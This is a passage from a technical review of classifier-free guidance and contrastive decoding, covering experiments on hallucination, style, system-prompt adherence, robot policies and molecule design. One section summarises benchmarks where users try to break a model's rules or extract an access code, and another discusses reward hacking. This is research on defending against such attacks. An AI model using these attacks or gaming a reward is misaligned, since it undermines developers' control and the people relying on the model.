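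The evidence from Ouro is weaker. Yu and colleagues tuned LoopCD's settings but kept NoiseCD's fixed. When both used fixed settings, NoiseCD did slightly better than LoopCD on HumanEval (by one task out of 164) and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. LoopCD still did better on GSM8K.

MTI's effect on Ouro depended on the scoring rule. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, MTI raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% under a lenient rule that accepts any equivalent answer. Under a strict rule about the answer's format, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 22.6%. In the earlier GSM8K experiments, guidance made more answers readable, so it can either improve or worsen formatting.

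LoopCD also introduced errors. In one case, greedy decoding correctly computed 43 × 3 as 129, but LoopCD wrote 1,293. Both the early and the final pass ranked the digit 2 first, but the early pass gave it a slightly higher probability, so the subtraction penalized the correct digit and a comma took its place. On GSM8K with Huginn, LoopCD corrected 1.49 wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. Given a net gain of about three points, it must have corrected roughly 10% of the answers and made 6% or 7% wrong.

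*DoubtLess* (2026) describes a stricter control for a method that steers a large model's chain of thought with a second model's predictions. The method prompts the second model for brief reasoning and for verbose reasoning, then adds the difference between the two sets of logits to the large model's logits. The control randomly shuffles these differences among the plausible tokens. This keeps the sizes of the changes the same, so any advantage of the method over the control must come from which tokens it raises and lowers.

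### Gains that come from greedy decoding

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant to stop models that describe pictures from mentioning objects that are not there. They found that most of the apparent benefit came from something other than the subtraction in the guidance formula, which these methods use at γ = 2. For the second prediction, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least useful parts of the image.

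These methods also use the plausibility constraint, which discards unlikely tokens and so makes random sampling more like greedy decoding, even without any subtraction. Bendre and colleagues therefore tested the constraint alone. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better. All three methods in the middle rows used the usual threshold of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
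|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On two of them, the constraint alone clearly beat both contrastive methods, so adding the subtraction made the captions worse. On LLaVA, SID did better than the constraint alone, but replacing its subtraction with random noise of similar size gave almost the same result (51.5%). Replacing VCD's subtraction with noise reduced errors from 57.2% to 51.4%.

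Bendre and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, higher than with any of the three contrastive methods they tried. They chose the constant that worked best on these questions, so one picked in advance might do less well. But the result shows that shifting the cutoff between "yes" and "no" can raise accuracy without adding any information about the picture. Guidance might have changed the BoolQ scores in the same way.

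The finding applies only partly to text. The constraint cannot explain LoopCD's gains over greedy decoding, because the top-ranked token always passes it. The same is true of MTI's main results, although greedy decoding was a poor baseline where it caused repetition. The criticism is more relevant to *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), which reports that a confidence-driven form of contrastive decoding improved math accuracy by about 3% to 5% on Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Its baseline was sampling at temperature 0.6, so a shift toward greedy choices could account for some of the gain.

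Sanchez and colleagues did not use the constraint, so their 2023 benchmark gains did not depend on it. Guidance can narrow the choice of tokens even without it, and their HumanEval results suggest that this was part of the benefit. Guidance improved CodeGen-2B's pass@1 by at most 2.6 points at a temperature of 0.8 and 1.4 points at 0.2, where sampling was already close to greedy. They tested no lower temperature, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under greedy decoding.

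## Effects on following instructions and on style

### The preference study

Sanchez and colleagues asked people to compare replies, because benchmarks with right answers cannot measure whether a model follows an instruction to sound sad or to answer in the form of a thesis. They compiled 25 system prompts and 46 user prompts, and sampled 1,740 random pairings. For each pairing, the chatbot GPT4All wrote one reply with ordinary sampling and one with guidance, at a scale picked at random from the whole numbers 1 to 6. Volunteers who did not know which reply was which chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better followed the user's prompt.

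Seventy-one people cast 611 votes. At γ = 3, they judged the guided reply better at following the system prompt 75% of the time, the highest figure at any scale. They judged it better at following the user's prompt 52% of the time, about chance, and this figure did not fall until γ reached 4.

If the votes were spread evenly, each scale received about 100. The margin of error is then about 8 points for the 75% and about 10 for the 52%. The preference at γ = 3 is too large to be due to chance, but the study could easily have missed a small loss of relevance. It also gives little evidence on whether 3 is better than 2 or 4.

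Most of the system prompts asked for a form or a tone, such as a rap, an epic poem, a Python program, a love letter or an irritating reply. One asked for a response "as an expert of the field". Nobody checked whether the replies were correct, so a vote for the guided reply to the expert prompt means only that it sounded more like an expert's.

A printed example at γ = 3 shows how style can displace content. The system prompt calls for a seductive response, and the user asks about a band called Halocene. The unguided reply ignores the system prompt and describes the band's genre, home city, first album and tour, though these details may be invented. The guided reply follows the system prompt much better, beginning "Oh darling" and keeping up the tone, but it says almost nothing about the band except that the music is "lush and anthemic".

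### Why style tolerates a higher scale

For code, Sanchez and colleagues got the best results at scales of 1.5 or less. The negative prompt is the most likely reason for the difference from the preference study. In that study, the second run had the chatbot's default system prompt and the same user question, so the prompts for the two runs differed by only a few words.

Suppose the instruction to be sad raises the probability that a reply starts with "Sadly" from 2% to 6%. Guidance at γ = 3 raises it to 38%. Later in the reply, a name that answers the user's question may have a probability of 90% under both system prompts, and guidance leaves it at 90%. A high scale therefore mostly affects the words that carry the tone.

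When guidance amplifies the whole prompt, the best scale is lower even for simple instructions. Sanchez and colleagues asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for code in a particular programming language or in any language, and took 100 samples at each scale. The output matched the request 73% of the time without guidance, 86% at γ = 1.25, 81% at 1.5 and 77% at 1.75. In translation from French to English, the best scales were between 1.1 and 1.25. Bloom-3B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 14.2 without guidance to 15.8 at γ = 1.1, then fell back to 14.2 at 1.25.

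These tasks also differ from the preference study in that one wrong token can break a program, whereas a reply can express sadness in many different words. A fairer test would keep the task fixed and change only the second prompt. Mu and colleagues ran such a test on S-RuLES, a set of games and security tasks in which the user tries to get the model to break rules. In one game, the model must answer questions about a secret word without repeating it. Guidance could amplify either the whole system prompt, including the game's description, or only the rules.

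Their results table gives two scores at each guidance scale. If the scores follow the order in which the text introduces the two versions, they favor amplifying only the rules. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% without guidance. At γ = 2, it scored 60.7% when guidance amplified the whole system prompt and 63.3% when it amplified only the rules. A fine-tuned version of the model showed the same pattern. Across both models and ten scales, amplifying only the rules scored higher in 19 comparisons and tied in one. This is modest support for the explanation, because each difference is within the margin of error and the comparisons share the same test cases.

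Following a prompt's format is also easier than doing the task well. Sanchez and colleagues asked CodeGen-350M for a function that returns a red square as an array of a given size, and took 1,600 samples at each of two scales. Guidance at γ = 2 raised the share that returned an array of the right shape from 18% to 34%. At the same scale, the model solved fewer HumanEval tasks than it did without guidance. The two results come from different prompts, but they suggest that a scale can improve format compliance and still be too high for the reasoning behind the code.

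### System prompts that users try to override

Sanchez and colleagues did not test guidance against prompt injection, in which someone inserts text to override the developer's instructions. Mu and colleagues did so two years later, and also tested instructions that conflict without any trickery. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, with the plausibility constraint and guidance scales from 1 to 2. The table gives the percentage of test cases passed. The "best" column shows the highest score at any scale, with that scale in brackets. The last two columns are for a version that Mu and colleagues had trained further to obey system prompts.

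| Test | What the model must do | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | Best | Trained further, γ = 1 | Trained further, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Keep to realistic rules when a user's request may conflict with them | 51.9 | 54.4 | 57.7 (1.7) | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | Keep to the rules after 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task | 63.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 (1.6) | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| S-RuLES | Keep to the rules of a game or security task | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.0 (1.6) | 85.3 | 85.9 |
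| TensorTrust | Guard an access code against players' attacks | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 (2.0) | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| S-IFEval | Obey precise constraints on the response | 66.6 | 75.5 | 77.2 (1.9) | 84.0 | 85.1 |

The gains in the "best" column are slightly inflated, because Mu and colleagues chose the best scale using the same cases they used to measure the gains. At a fixed scale of 1.5, the improvements on the distractor test (15 points) and S-IFEval (9 points) are still well outside the margin of error, but the other three are not.

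The distractors probably gave the largest gain because they fill the conversation with examples of tasks such as translation, which draw the model away from its instructions. The examples appear in both runs, so their influence largely cancels in the subtraction, while the system prompt's influence grows. In this case, ordinary sampling gave the prompt less weight than the developer wanted, and guidance restored some of that weight.

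After further training, the model without guidance beat the original model's best guided score on all five tests. Adding guidance at γ = 1.5 then changed its scores by about a point or less. The training used roughly 150,000 example conversations and 30,000 pairs of better and worse replies, so it took a lot of work to prepare, but it adds no computation to each reply.

Guidance compared well with another use of extra computation, having the model check and edit its own first reply. When Mu and colleagues tried this with the original model, its scores rose on three tests and fell on the two that contain most of the deliberate attacks.

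They were surprised that guidance worked at all, since models usually perform best in conditions close to their training, and guided sampling departs from those conditions. They suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanism for obeying system prompts. The retrained model's results fit this explanation, because guidance can add little to a mechanism that already works at nearly full strength.

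### Opposed prompts

Bi and colleagues' method, PromptCD, uses a negative prompt that asks for the opposite of the desired behavior. They tested it on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training and counted how often its answer followed the passage. Another set, SafeEdit, contains 1,350 adversarial requests for harmful content, and an automatic classifier judges whether each reply is safe.

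The table shows the share of answers that followed the passage on one dataset, Natural Questions (NQ), and the share of attacks that the models resisted. For NQ, it also shows the result for the better of two ordinary prompts that tell the model to rely on the passage. The fluency score is based on short word sequences, and higher is better.

| Model | NQ, no added prompt | NQ, better prompt | NQ, PromptCD | Attacks resisted, ordinary | Attacks resisted, PromptCD | Fluency, ordinary | Fluency, PromptCD |
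|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 40.6 | 96.7 | 7.01 | 7.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 95.3 | 7.46 | 5.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 | 9.9 | 38.7 | 7.66 | 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 8.01 | 6.44 |

Much of PromptCD's improvement in following passages comes from asking the model to follow them, before any subtraction. Averaged over three datasets and four models, models followed the passage 23 percentage points more often with PromptCD than with no added prompt, but only 3 points more often than with the better of the two ordinary prompts. In two of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the ordinary prompt did better. PromptCD had a clearer advantage in suppressing answers from memory. With Mistral on NQ, these answers fell from 17% under the better ordinary prompt to 4% under PromptCD.

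The gains in resisting attacks are much larger, but they are measured against the models' ordinary replies and two methods that edit the models' weights. A plain instruction to refuse harmful requests might have produced part of the gain. A strong push toward refusal could also make the models refuse harmless requests more often, which the safety scores don't measure.

Fluency fell on three of the four models. Bi and colleagues describe PromptCD as preserving fluency, which is fair compared with one of the editing methods, which cut Llama 3's score to 1.50. But Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each lost about a fifth of their score relative to ordinary sampling. Their resistance to attacks also rose the most, by 83 and 58 points. Llama 2 gained 56 points with no loss of fluency, so a large change in behavior does not always come with a decline in style.

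PromptCD also raised scores for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, Llama 3 chose the best answer 49% of the time, up from 32%. Mistral improved only from 49% to 51%. Prompting for honesty can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't use by default, and the effect depends on how much unused knowledge there is.

### Models that write a whole text at once

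Text diffusion models start from noise and refine every token of a text together. Guidance is standard in image diffusion, but *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been difficult to apply to text diffusion. Some text diffusion models do use it. ELF uses classifier-free guidance with the model's own running estimate of the finished text in place of a prompt. FLM uses autoguidance, which subtracts the predictions of a weaker version of the same model, much as contrastive decoding does.

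Dilip and colleagues get the weaker prediction from a probe, a small network that takes as input the main model's internal state at an early layer. The probe replaces a second full pass and needs about 2% of the main model's computation. They measure quality by the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 Large, where lower is better, and diversity by the entropy of its token counts. Stronger guidance usually lowers both, so they compare methods at equal entropy. At an entropy of 5.40, about that of the human-written web text they used, their method lowered the perplexity of the largest ELF model's text from 38 to 23.

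The guided text matches human text on one measure of variety, but that measure doesn't depend on word order. Perplexity is low when another model can easily predict the text, whether or not the text makes sense. One of the guided samples, with a perplexity of 25, contains the phrase "more wealthy low-income families". It has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes than the unguided sample, but its argument is no clearer.

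The experiments on autoguidance suggest why it so often fails for text. Dilip and colleagues trained two models from scratch and saved copies along the way. Early in training, the models repeated the same phrases, so entropy was low. Entropy then climbed steeply, and afterward the text gradually improved. Only copies saved before the climb worked as the weaker model. Every later copy led to over-guidance and the output collapsed, even though later copies resembled the finished model more closely.

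Dilip and colleagues hypothesized that useful guidance pulls the model away from the repetitive region, and their experiments supported this. The result matches earlier ones on images and on DeepSeek-R1-7B, where the subtraction also helped by removing repetition. A late copy no longer has that obvious fault, so guidance may instead amplify small differences that have little to do with quality. The finding is about pairs of models and doesn't establish a safe scale for guidance with a prompt. It does show that a more similar second prediction isn't always better, which limits what we can conclude from the narrow contrasts between system prompts. Those contrasts were small but concerned exactly the behavior the user wanted.

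Dilip and colleagues also had to change how they scored multiple-choice answers, because guidance moves the model away from the distribution it learned and so magnifies errors in the last step of decoding.

### Amplifying what training changed

The second prediction can also come from the same language model before a later stage of training. Guidance then amplifies whatever changes that training made, including ones the developer did not intend.

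Suppose training on new data raises the probability that a model opens its reply with a certain harmful suggestion from one in ten million to one in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 100,000 replies to see it once. Because training made the suggestion 100 times as likely, guidance multiplies its new probability by about 10 at γ = 1.5 and by about 100 at γ = 2. At γ = 2, a tester would need about 1,000 replies to see it once. At γ = 3, 9% of replies would open with it.

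This could make a good search tool, but it would find only behavior that training made more likely, so it would miss a harmful suggestion that was just as rare before training. Guidance could also exaggerate a slight change of tone into statements that the trained model would almost never make. The tester can check for this by computing the text's probability under the trained model without guidance. The amplified rate alone doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the harmful suggestion. Anyone who used such a pair of models to improve replies would amplify the harmful suggestion along with the improvement.

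### How widely people use guidance

Developers commonly use guidance to generate images, but the 2026 paper on token credit assignment reports that they do not commonly use it to run large language models. The experiments with prompts and guidance described above all used open models, partly because the method needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step. Someone who receives only finished text from a company's model cannot apply it.

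The most obvious reason for a company not to offer classifier-free guidance is cost. It requires a second pass through the model for each token, so the same chips can serve only about half as many users. A model twice the size would cost about the same to run and would not require choosing a guidance scale.

Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that a guidance scale that works in one context may work poorly in another, and their best values range from 1.1 for some translation to 3 for style. A chatbot may have to translate a paragraph, write a program and adopt a cheerful tone in the same conversation, which makes it hard to choose one scale. A developer could guide only some tokens or only part of the prompt, but would then have to decide which.

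Training has also removed much of the need for guidance. Sanchez and colleagues note that earlier methods for controlling a model's probabilities fell out of favor once models learned to follow instructions, because users could just ask for "very happy text". Their translation tests show the same thing on a small scale. Giving Bloom-3B one worked example raised its score from 14.2 to 29.8, and adding guidance then lowered it. Guidance also lowered the scores of mT0, a model already trained to follow prompts. In Mu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, released in 2025, scored between 82% and 94% without guidance and beat the guided Llama model on all five measures.

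Guidance did help an instruction-trained Llama model deal with distractors. It also needs no new data, which makes it attractive to people who use an open model and can't afford to retrain it. The extra computation may be avoidable too. Dilip and colleagues trained a diffusion model to reproduce its own guided predictions in fewer than 10,000 steps, and it then kept the full benefit without the probe. When they attached a new probe and applied guidance again, the model improved further. If developers did this with ordinary language models, users would receive guided text from what looked like ordinary sampling.

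## Guidance as optimization toward the prompt

Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to avoid maximizing a goal. Guidance has no explicit goal, but the tilted distribution it targets is the exact solution of an optimization problem whose goal is to make the prompt easy to infer from the text.

### The goal and the penalty

Let Q be any distribution over complete texts. For a guidance scale γ above 1, the tilted distribution is the Q that maximizes:

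(average of log P(c|x) over texts drawn from Q) − 1/(γ−1) × (KL divergence of Q from p(x|c))

The first term rewards texts that probably came with the prompt, and the second penalizes Q for moving away from ordinary sampling. Multiplying the whole expression by γ − 1 doesn't change which Q is best, and the two terms then combine into:

log Z − (KL divergence of Q from the tilted distribution)

Here Z, the sum of p(x|c) · P(c|x)^(γ−1) over all texts x, doesn't depend on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best Q is the tilted distribution.

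The guidance scale γ sets the weight of the penalty, which is 2 at γ = 1.5, 0.5 at γ = 3 and 0.1 at γ = 11. As γ falls to 1, the weight grows without limit and the result approaches ordinary sampling. As γ grows without limit, the weight falls to zero and the result approaches pure maximization.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) derives an equivalent result with the divergence measured from the unconditional distribution, so the weight becomes 1/γ. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024), a method for training image generators, derives the same connection through reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying to earn a reward. If the reward is log(p(x|c)/p(x)) and the penalty has weight β, the solution is guidance at a scale of 1 + 1/β.

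Guidance solves this problem inefficiently because it doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. In the earlier two-token example, guidance at γ = 2 raises the average of log P(c|x) from −0.73 to −0.60 bits, at a KL divergence of 0.048 bits from ordinary sampling. The tilted distribution at a scale of about 1.48 reaches the same average with a divergence of 0.031 bits, the lowest possible for any distribution with that average.

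Chen and colleagues found a similar inefficiency in a simple diffusion example with two overlapping clusters. When the label was about equally clear in both, guided samples had moved further from the original data than samples from the tilted distribution. To correct this, they learn a different guidance scale for each noise level, which brings the output closer to the tilted distribution.

The reward has an upper limit because P(c|x) cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. Once a text makes its prompt certain, further signals of that prompt add nothing to the reward. With a negative prompt, the reward is instead the logarithm of p(x|c)/p(x|c̄), which has no upper limit.

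### Matching a description and being good

Truth and usefulness affect this goal only through the prompt. Even prompting for quality can produce the wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) shows this for numerical ratings. Suppose every training text has a grader's score, which equals the text's true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of one point. A user prompts for a text with a score of 8.

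Guidance multiplies the unconditional probability of each text by a factor that depends on how far its quality is from 8. If a text of quality 8 has a factor of 1, texts of quality 7 and 9 have a factor of 0.61 at γ = 1 and 0.08 at γ = 5. Texts of quality 6 and 10 have a factor of 0.14 at γ = 1 and 0.00005 at γ = 5. Stronger guidance therefore suppresses the best texts as severely as mediocre ones. Asking for a score far above any in the training data would avoid this in theory, but the model has not been trained on such scores.

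Zhou and Levine instead use two requests, one for a high score and one for a low score. They multiply the difference between the two predictions and add it to the unconditional prediction. With requests for 9 and 5, a text of quality A gets this addition to its log-probability, before any multiplication:

[−(9 − A)² + (5 − A)²] / 2 = 4A − 28

The A² terms cancel, so the addition rises steadily with quality. The result is the best trade-off between quality itself and divergence from the unconditional distribution.

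This works only if the model has learned to respond to the score. Zhou and Levine measured this response on 20 tasks, using models that choose actions for simulated robots. In a model trained in the usual way, changing the requested quality from the 10th percentile to the 90th affected the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. The quality of the actions was often similar whatever the request. If the request barely changes the prediction, guidance has little useful information to amplify.

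### When the prompt says an action was good

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), Frans, Park and colleagues identify conditions under which guidance does improve quality. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded attempts at a task and cannot make new ones. A policy gives each action a probability in each situation. The policy that produced the recordings is p(a|s), where a is the action and s is the situation.

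The advantage of an action is how much more reward a player can expect by taking it once and then following the recorded policy, compared with following the recorded policy from the start. Frans and colleagues consider new policies of the form:

new policy(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) × f(advantage of a in s)

The function f must be nonnegative and must never fall as the advantage rises. Any policy built with such an f provably earns at least as much reward on average as the recorded policy.

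The proof starts with a single decision and two actions drawn independently from the recorded policy. The action with the higher value has an f at least as high, so the product of the difference in value and the difference in f is never negative. Averaging over all pairs shows that the average of value × f is at least the average value times the average f. Dividing by the average f shows that the expected value under the new policy is at least as high as under the recorded policy.

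For example, suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the recorded policy picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Their average value is 3.5. If f is 1, 2 and 4 for the three actions, the average rises to 5.8.

The second step extends this to a series of decisions. Suppose that, in every situation, making one choice with the new policy and then following the recorded policy is at least as good as following the recorded policy from the start. A standard theorem of reinforcement learning then implies that using the new policy throughout is also at least as good as using the recorded one.

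Let f be proportional to the probability that an action carries the label "good". By Bayes' rule, a model prompted with that label follows p(a|s) × f. Guidance with scale γ targets p(a|s) × f^γ, and f^γ also satisfies the two conditions, so the theorem covers every γ ≥ 0. In the example with three actions, γ = 2 gives an average value of 7.8. If f is the exponential of the advantage, then log P(good|a) is the advantage plus a constant, so the goal of the optimization is quality itself.

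The guarantee is relative to the recorded behavior (γ = 0), not to ordinary prompting (γ = 1). More guidance can make results worse even if every probability is exact. Suppose a player first goes left or right, each with probability 0.5. Going left always earns 6. Going right leads to a second choice, which is equally likely to earn 10 or 0 under the recorded policy, so going right earns 5 on average and looks slightly worse. Suppose also that f doubles with each extra point of advantage.

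At γ = 1, the player goes left two-thirds of the time and almost always makes the correct second choice, for an average of 7.3. At γ = 3, the player goes left eight times in nine and averages 6.4. Both results beat the recorded average of 5.5, as the theorem requires. The average is lower at γ = 3 because strong guidance makes the player go left more often, and left was the better option when later choices were random but is the worse one once those choices improve.

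The theorem also requires better actions to be at least as likely to carry the label. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, 28% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but have impressive citations. If graders mark 80%, 10% and 95% of these as good, respectively, the share of correct answers is 92% at γ = 1 and 96% at γ = 2, but falls to 94% at γ = 5 and 53% at γ = 20. The parodies among the expert texts gained share in the same way.

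### Results on simulated robots

Frans and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a close relative of diffusion models to generate actions. They trained one network with and without the label, then chose the guidance scale when generating actions.

In the first tests by Frans and colleagues, a separately trained model estimated each action's advantage, and the label was "good" if the estimate was zero or higher. Guidance had or tied for the highest average success rate on 13 of 17 tasks. On one version of a manipulation task called Square, it succeeded 50.0% of the time and the best alternative 15.6%. On a large maze, it succeeded 75% of the time, while two alternatives reached 98%. The researchers picked the best of five scales between 1 and 3 for each task and did not list the results for γ = 1 separately, so some of the gain may come from the label alone.

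The second set separates the two effects. The prompt was a goal, such as a position in a maze, and the model learned which actions came before the robot reached that goal in the recordings. The recordings showed what the robot reached, so no model had to evaluate the actions. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks and the average over all 24. Every guided result used a scale of 3.

| Task | No goal (γ = 0) | Goal in prompt (γ = 1) | Guidance (γ = 3) |
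|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 15% | 42% | 53% |
| Moving one cube, from images | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Point robot, maze with teleporters | 0% | 46% | 41% |
| Average of 24 tasks | 3% | 17% | 22% |

Prompting with the goal produced most of the average gain, and guidance added about 6 percentage points. Guidance raised the success rate on 17 tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on four. Three of those four were tasks that no method could solve more than occasionally.

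### Where the gains stop

Frans and colleagues report that performance generally rises with the guidance scale, but on some tasks it declines past a certain point. They think this happens because the robot's actions have moved too far from the recorded data.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, found a similar limit in a different kind of system when they added guidance to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The current situation served as the prompt, and the second prediction came from the same network without that information.

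In CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the average score after 100,000 training steps rose from 338 at γ = 1 to 459 at γ = 20, out of a possible 500. The only actions are left and right. If the second prediction is split almost evenly between them, guidance has almost the same effect as a low temperature, which could explain why such a high scale did no harm.

In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, the average score after a million steps rose from 2,296 at γ = 1 to 3,509 at γ = 1.2, then fell to 2,254 at γ = 1.5. These averages come from five training runs and have wide margins of error. Qi and colleagues had also trained the network with γ = 1.1, so part of the initial rise may come from returning to the training conditions. PPO without guidance scored 3,056.

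In theory, the scale should make no difference in the first set of tests by Frans and colleagues. They label an action "good" if its advantage is at least zero, so f is either 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power does not change it. They acknowledge this, but found that varying the scale could still improve performance.

These gains may arise because guided diffusion tends to push samples toward the far edge of a class, as Chidambaram and colleagues proved in one dimension. This helps if the actions furthest from the bad ones are also the best. The network may also respond too weakly to the label, as Zhou and Levine found in similar models, and guidance may correct for this. Neither explanation is part of the theorem, so the gains are not evidence that the theorem describes what happens in practice.

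A yes-or-no label also discards information about how good each action is. Zhou and Levine report that their method, which uses numerical scores, outperformed earlier methods on 26 tasks, and that the yes-or-no version usually did worse. Levine is an author of both papers.

### Designing molecules with a language model

*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* extends the idea to language models. Peysakhovich and Berman trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters. Each training prompt listed properties of the molecule, such as its weight and how well it dissolves in fat. Given such a list, the trained model wrote valid molecules over 99% of the time and matched more than 95% of the properties on average.

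They then defined 24 rewards that combine such properties in the ways a medicinal chemist might want. One, for example, favors heavy molecules that also resemble known drugs. To guide the model toward a reward, they take these steps:

1. They draw up to 64 property lists from real molecules and compute the reward for each list.
2. At every token, they run the model once with each list and once without any.
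3. They average the differences between the predictions with and without a list, giving positive weight to lists with above-average rewards and negative weight to the others.
4. They multiply this average by γ and add it to the prediction without a list.

In this method, γ = 0 gives the base model, and no value of γ corresponds to ordinary prompting. Like Zhou and Levine's method, the method contrasts good descriptions with bad ones, so nobody needs to know the best combination of properties in advance.

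Calculating an action's true value would require averaging the probability ratios, but the program averages their logarithms, which is simpler. This undervalues tokens that could lead to very different outcomes. Peysakhovich and Berman also allow only tokens from the smallest set that holds 95% of the base model's probability, because the ratios are unreliable for rare tokens.

The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the base model's average reward and 1 is the reward for the best combination of properties the researchers could identify. Reinforcement learning trains a separate model for each reward.

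| Method | Mean over 24 rewards | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 8 property lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Guidance, 64 property lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Prompting with the best combination | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With 64 lists, guidance came close to the result of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and Peysakhovich and Berman report that it did not make the molecules less varied. Guidance requires no training for a new reward, but each token takes 65 passes through the model.

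Rewards rose somewhat from γ = 1 to γ = 2, then stayed the same at 4 and 8. The restriction on tokens may be the reason, since a higher γ can only move probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

Ordinary prompting did better than guidance on average when the best combination of properties was known, but it failed when that combination was rare in the training data. For a reward that favors druglike molecules that don't dissolve easily in fat, prompting scored −0.14, worse than the base model, while guidance scored 0.59.

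### Why reinforcement learning went further

On three of the 24 rewards, reinforcement learning scored above 1, meaning it beat the best combination of properties identified from the data. For heavy, druglike molecules, it scored 2.84 and guidance scored 0.59. These three rewards account for most of its lead over guidance. On the other 21, reinforcement learning averaged 0.58 after 2,000 steps, and guidance averaged 0.51.

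The highest-scoring molecules were chemically valid but very unlike anything in the training data. Peysakhovich and Berman consider it unclear whether this was legitimate optimization or reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without achieving what its designer wanted. The formula for the heavy-molecule reward shows how the two can be hard to tell apart. It takes the molecule's weight in excess of 300, divides it by 200, and adds a druglikeness score that cannot exceed 1. Every extra 200 units of weight therefore add as much to the reward as the whole range of druglikeness, and the weight term has no upper limit. A chemist who chose this formula probably had molecules of ordinary size in mind.

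The contrast suggests that guidance can achieve much of the improvement available near the base model's usual output, but that the most extreme scores require moving away from that output. A molecule that resembles known drugs is also more likely to meet requirements that the formula omits.

But the experiment doesn't show that guidance is inherently safer. Reinforcement learning and exact guidance can have the same solution if they use the same reward and divergence penalty. Here, the penalty for reinforcement learning was weak or absent. Peysakhovich and Berman tried weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, along with other settings, and kept the combination that earned the highest reward without training breaking down. Reinforcement learning also updated the model thousands of times, so each round could start from molecules the original model would rarely have generated. Guidance reweighted the predictions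 of one fixed model and could choose only likely tokens. The experiment did not vary these differences separately, so it doesn't show which one kept the guided molecules closer to the data.

Guidance also produced unfamiliar molecules, since a series of likely tokens can add up to an unusual one. It scored 1.16 on a reward for molecules that pass easily through cell membranes, compared with 2.10 for reinforcement learning.

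Reinforcement learning often reduces variety as it concentrates on whatever currently earns the most reward. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the guidance formula to counter this, combining a policy that explores with one that pursues the reward. The scale is between 0 and 1, so the result lies between the two policies, and the variety comes from keeping the scale below 1.

Peysakhovich and Berman also tried to make the effect of guidance permanent by training the model to reproduce its own guided predictions. Fifty steps of this training gave reinforcement learning a much faster start. Longer training brought little further improvement, and the model eventually broke down. Alternating between this training and reinforcement learning helped with some rewards early on but was generally unstable. They believe the instability arose because the predictions used for guidance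 still reflected the molecules the original model wrote, while the model they were guiding now wrote different ones.

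## Whether the quantilizer's bound survives guidance

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Guidance has a limit of the same form if the model's two predictions obey Bayes' rule and a program samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Real systems rarely meet these conditions. The limit follows from the definitions Sanchez and colleagues use, but it is not a published theorem.

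### The best case

Take the prompted model's ordinary output, p(x|c), as the base distribution. Let Z be the average of P(c|x)^(γ−1) over texts from that base. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each text by P(c|x)^(γ−1) and divides by Z to rescale, so the density ratio is:

tilted probability of x / p(x|c) = P(c|x)^(γ−1) / Z

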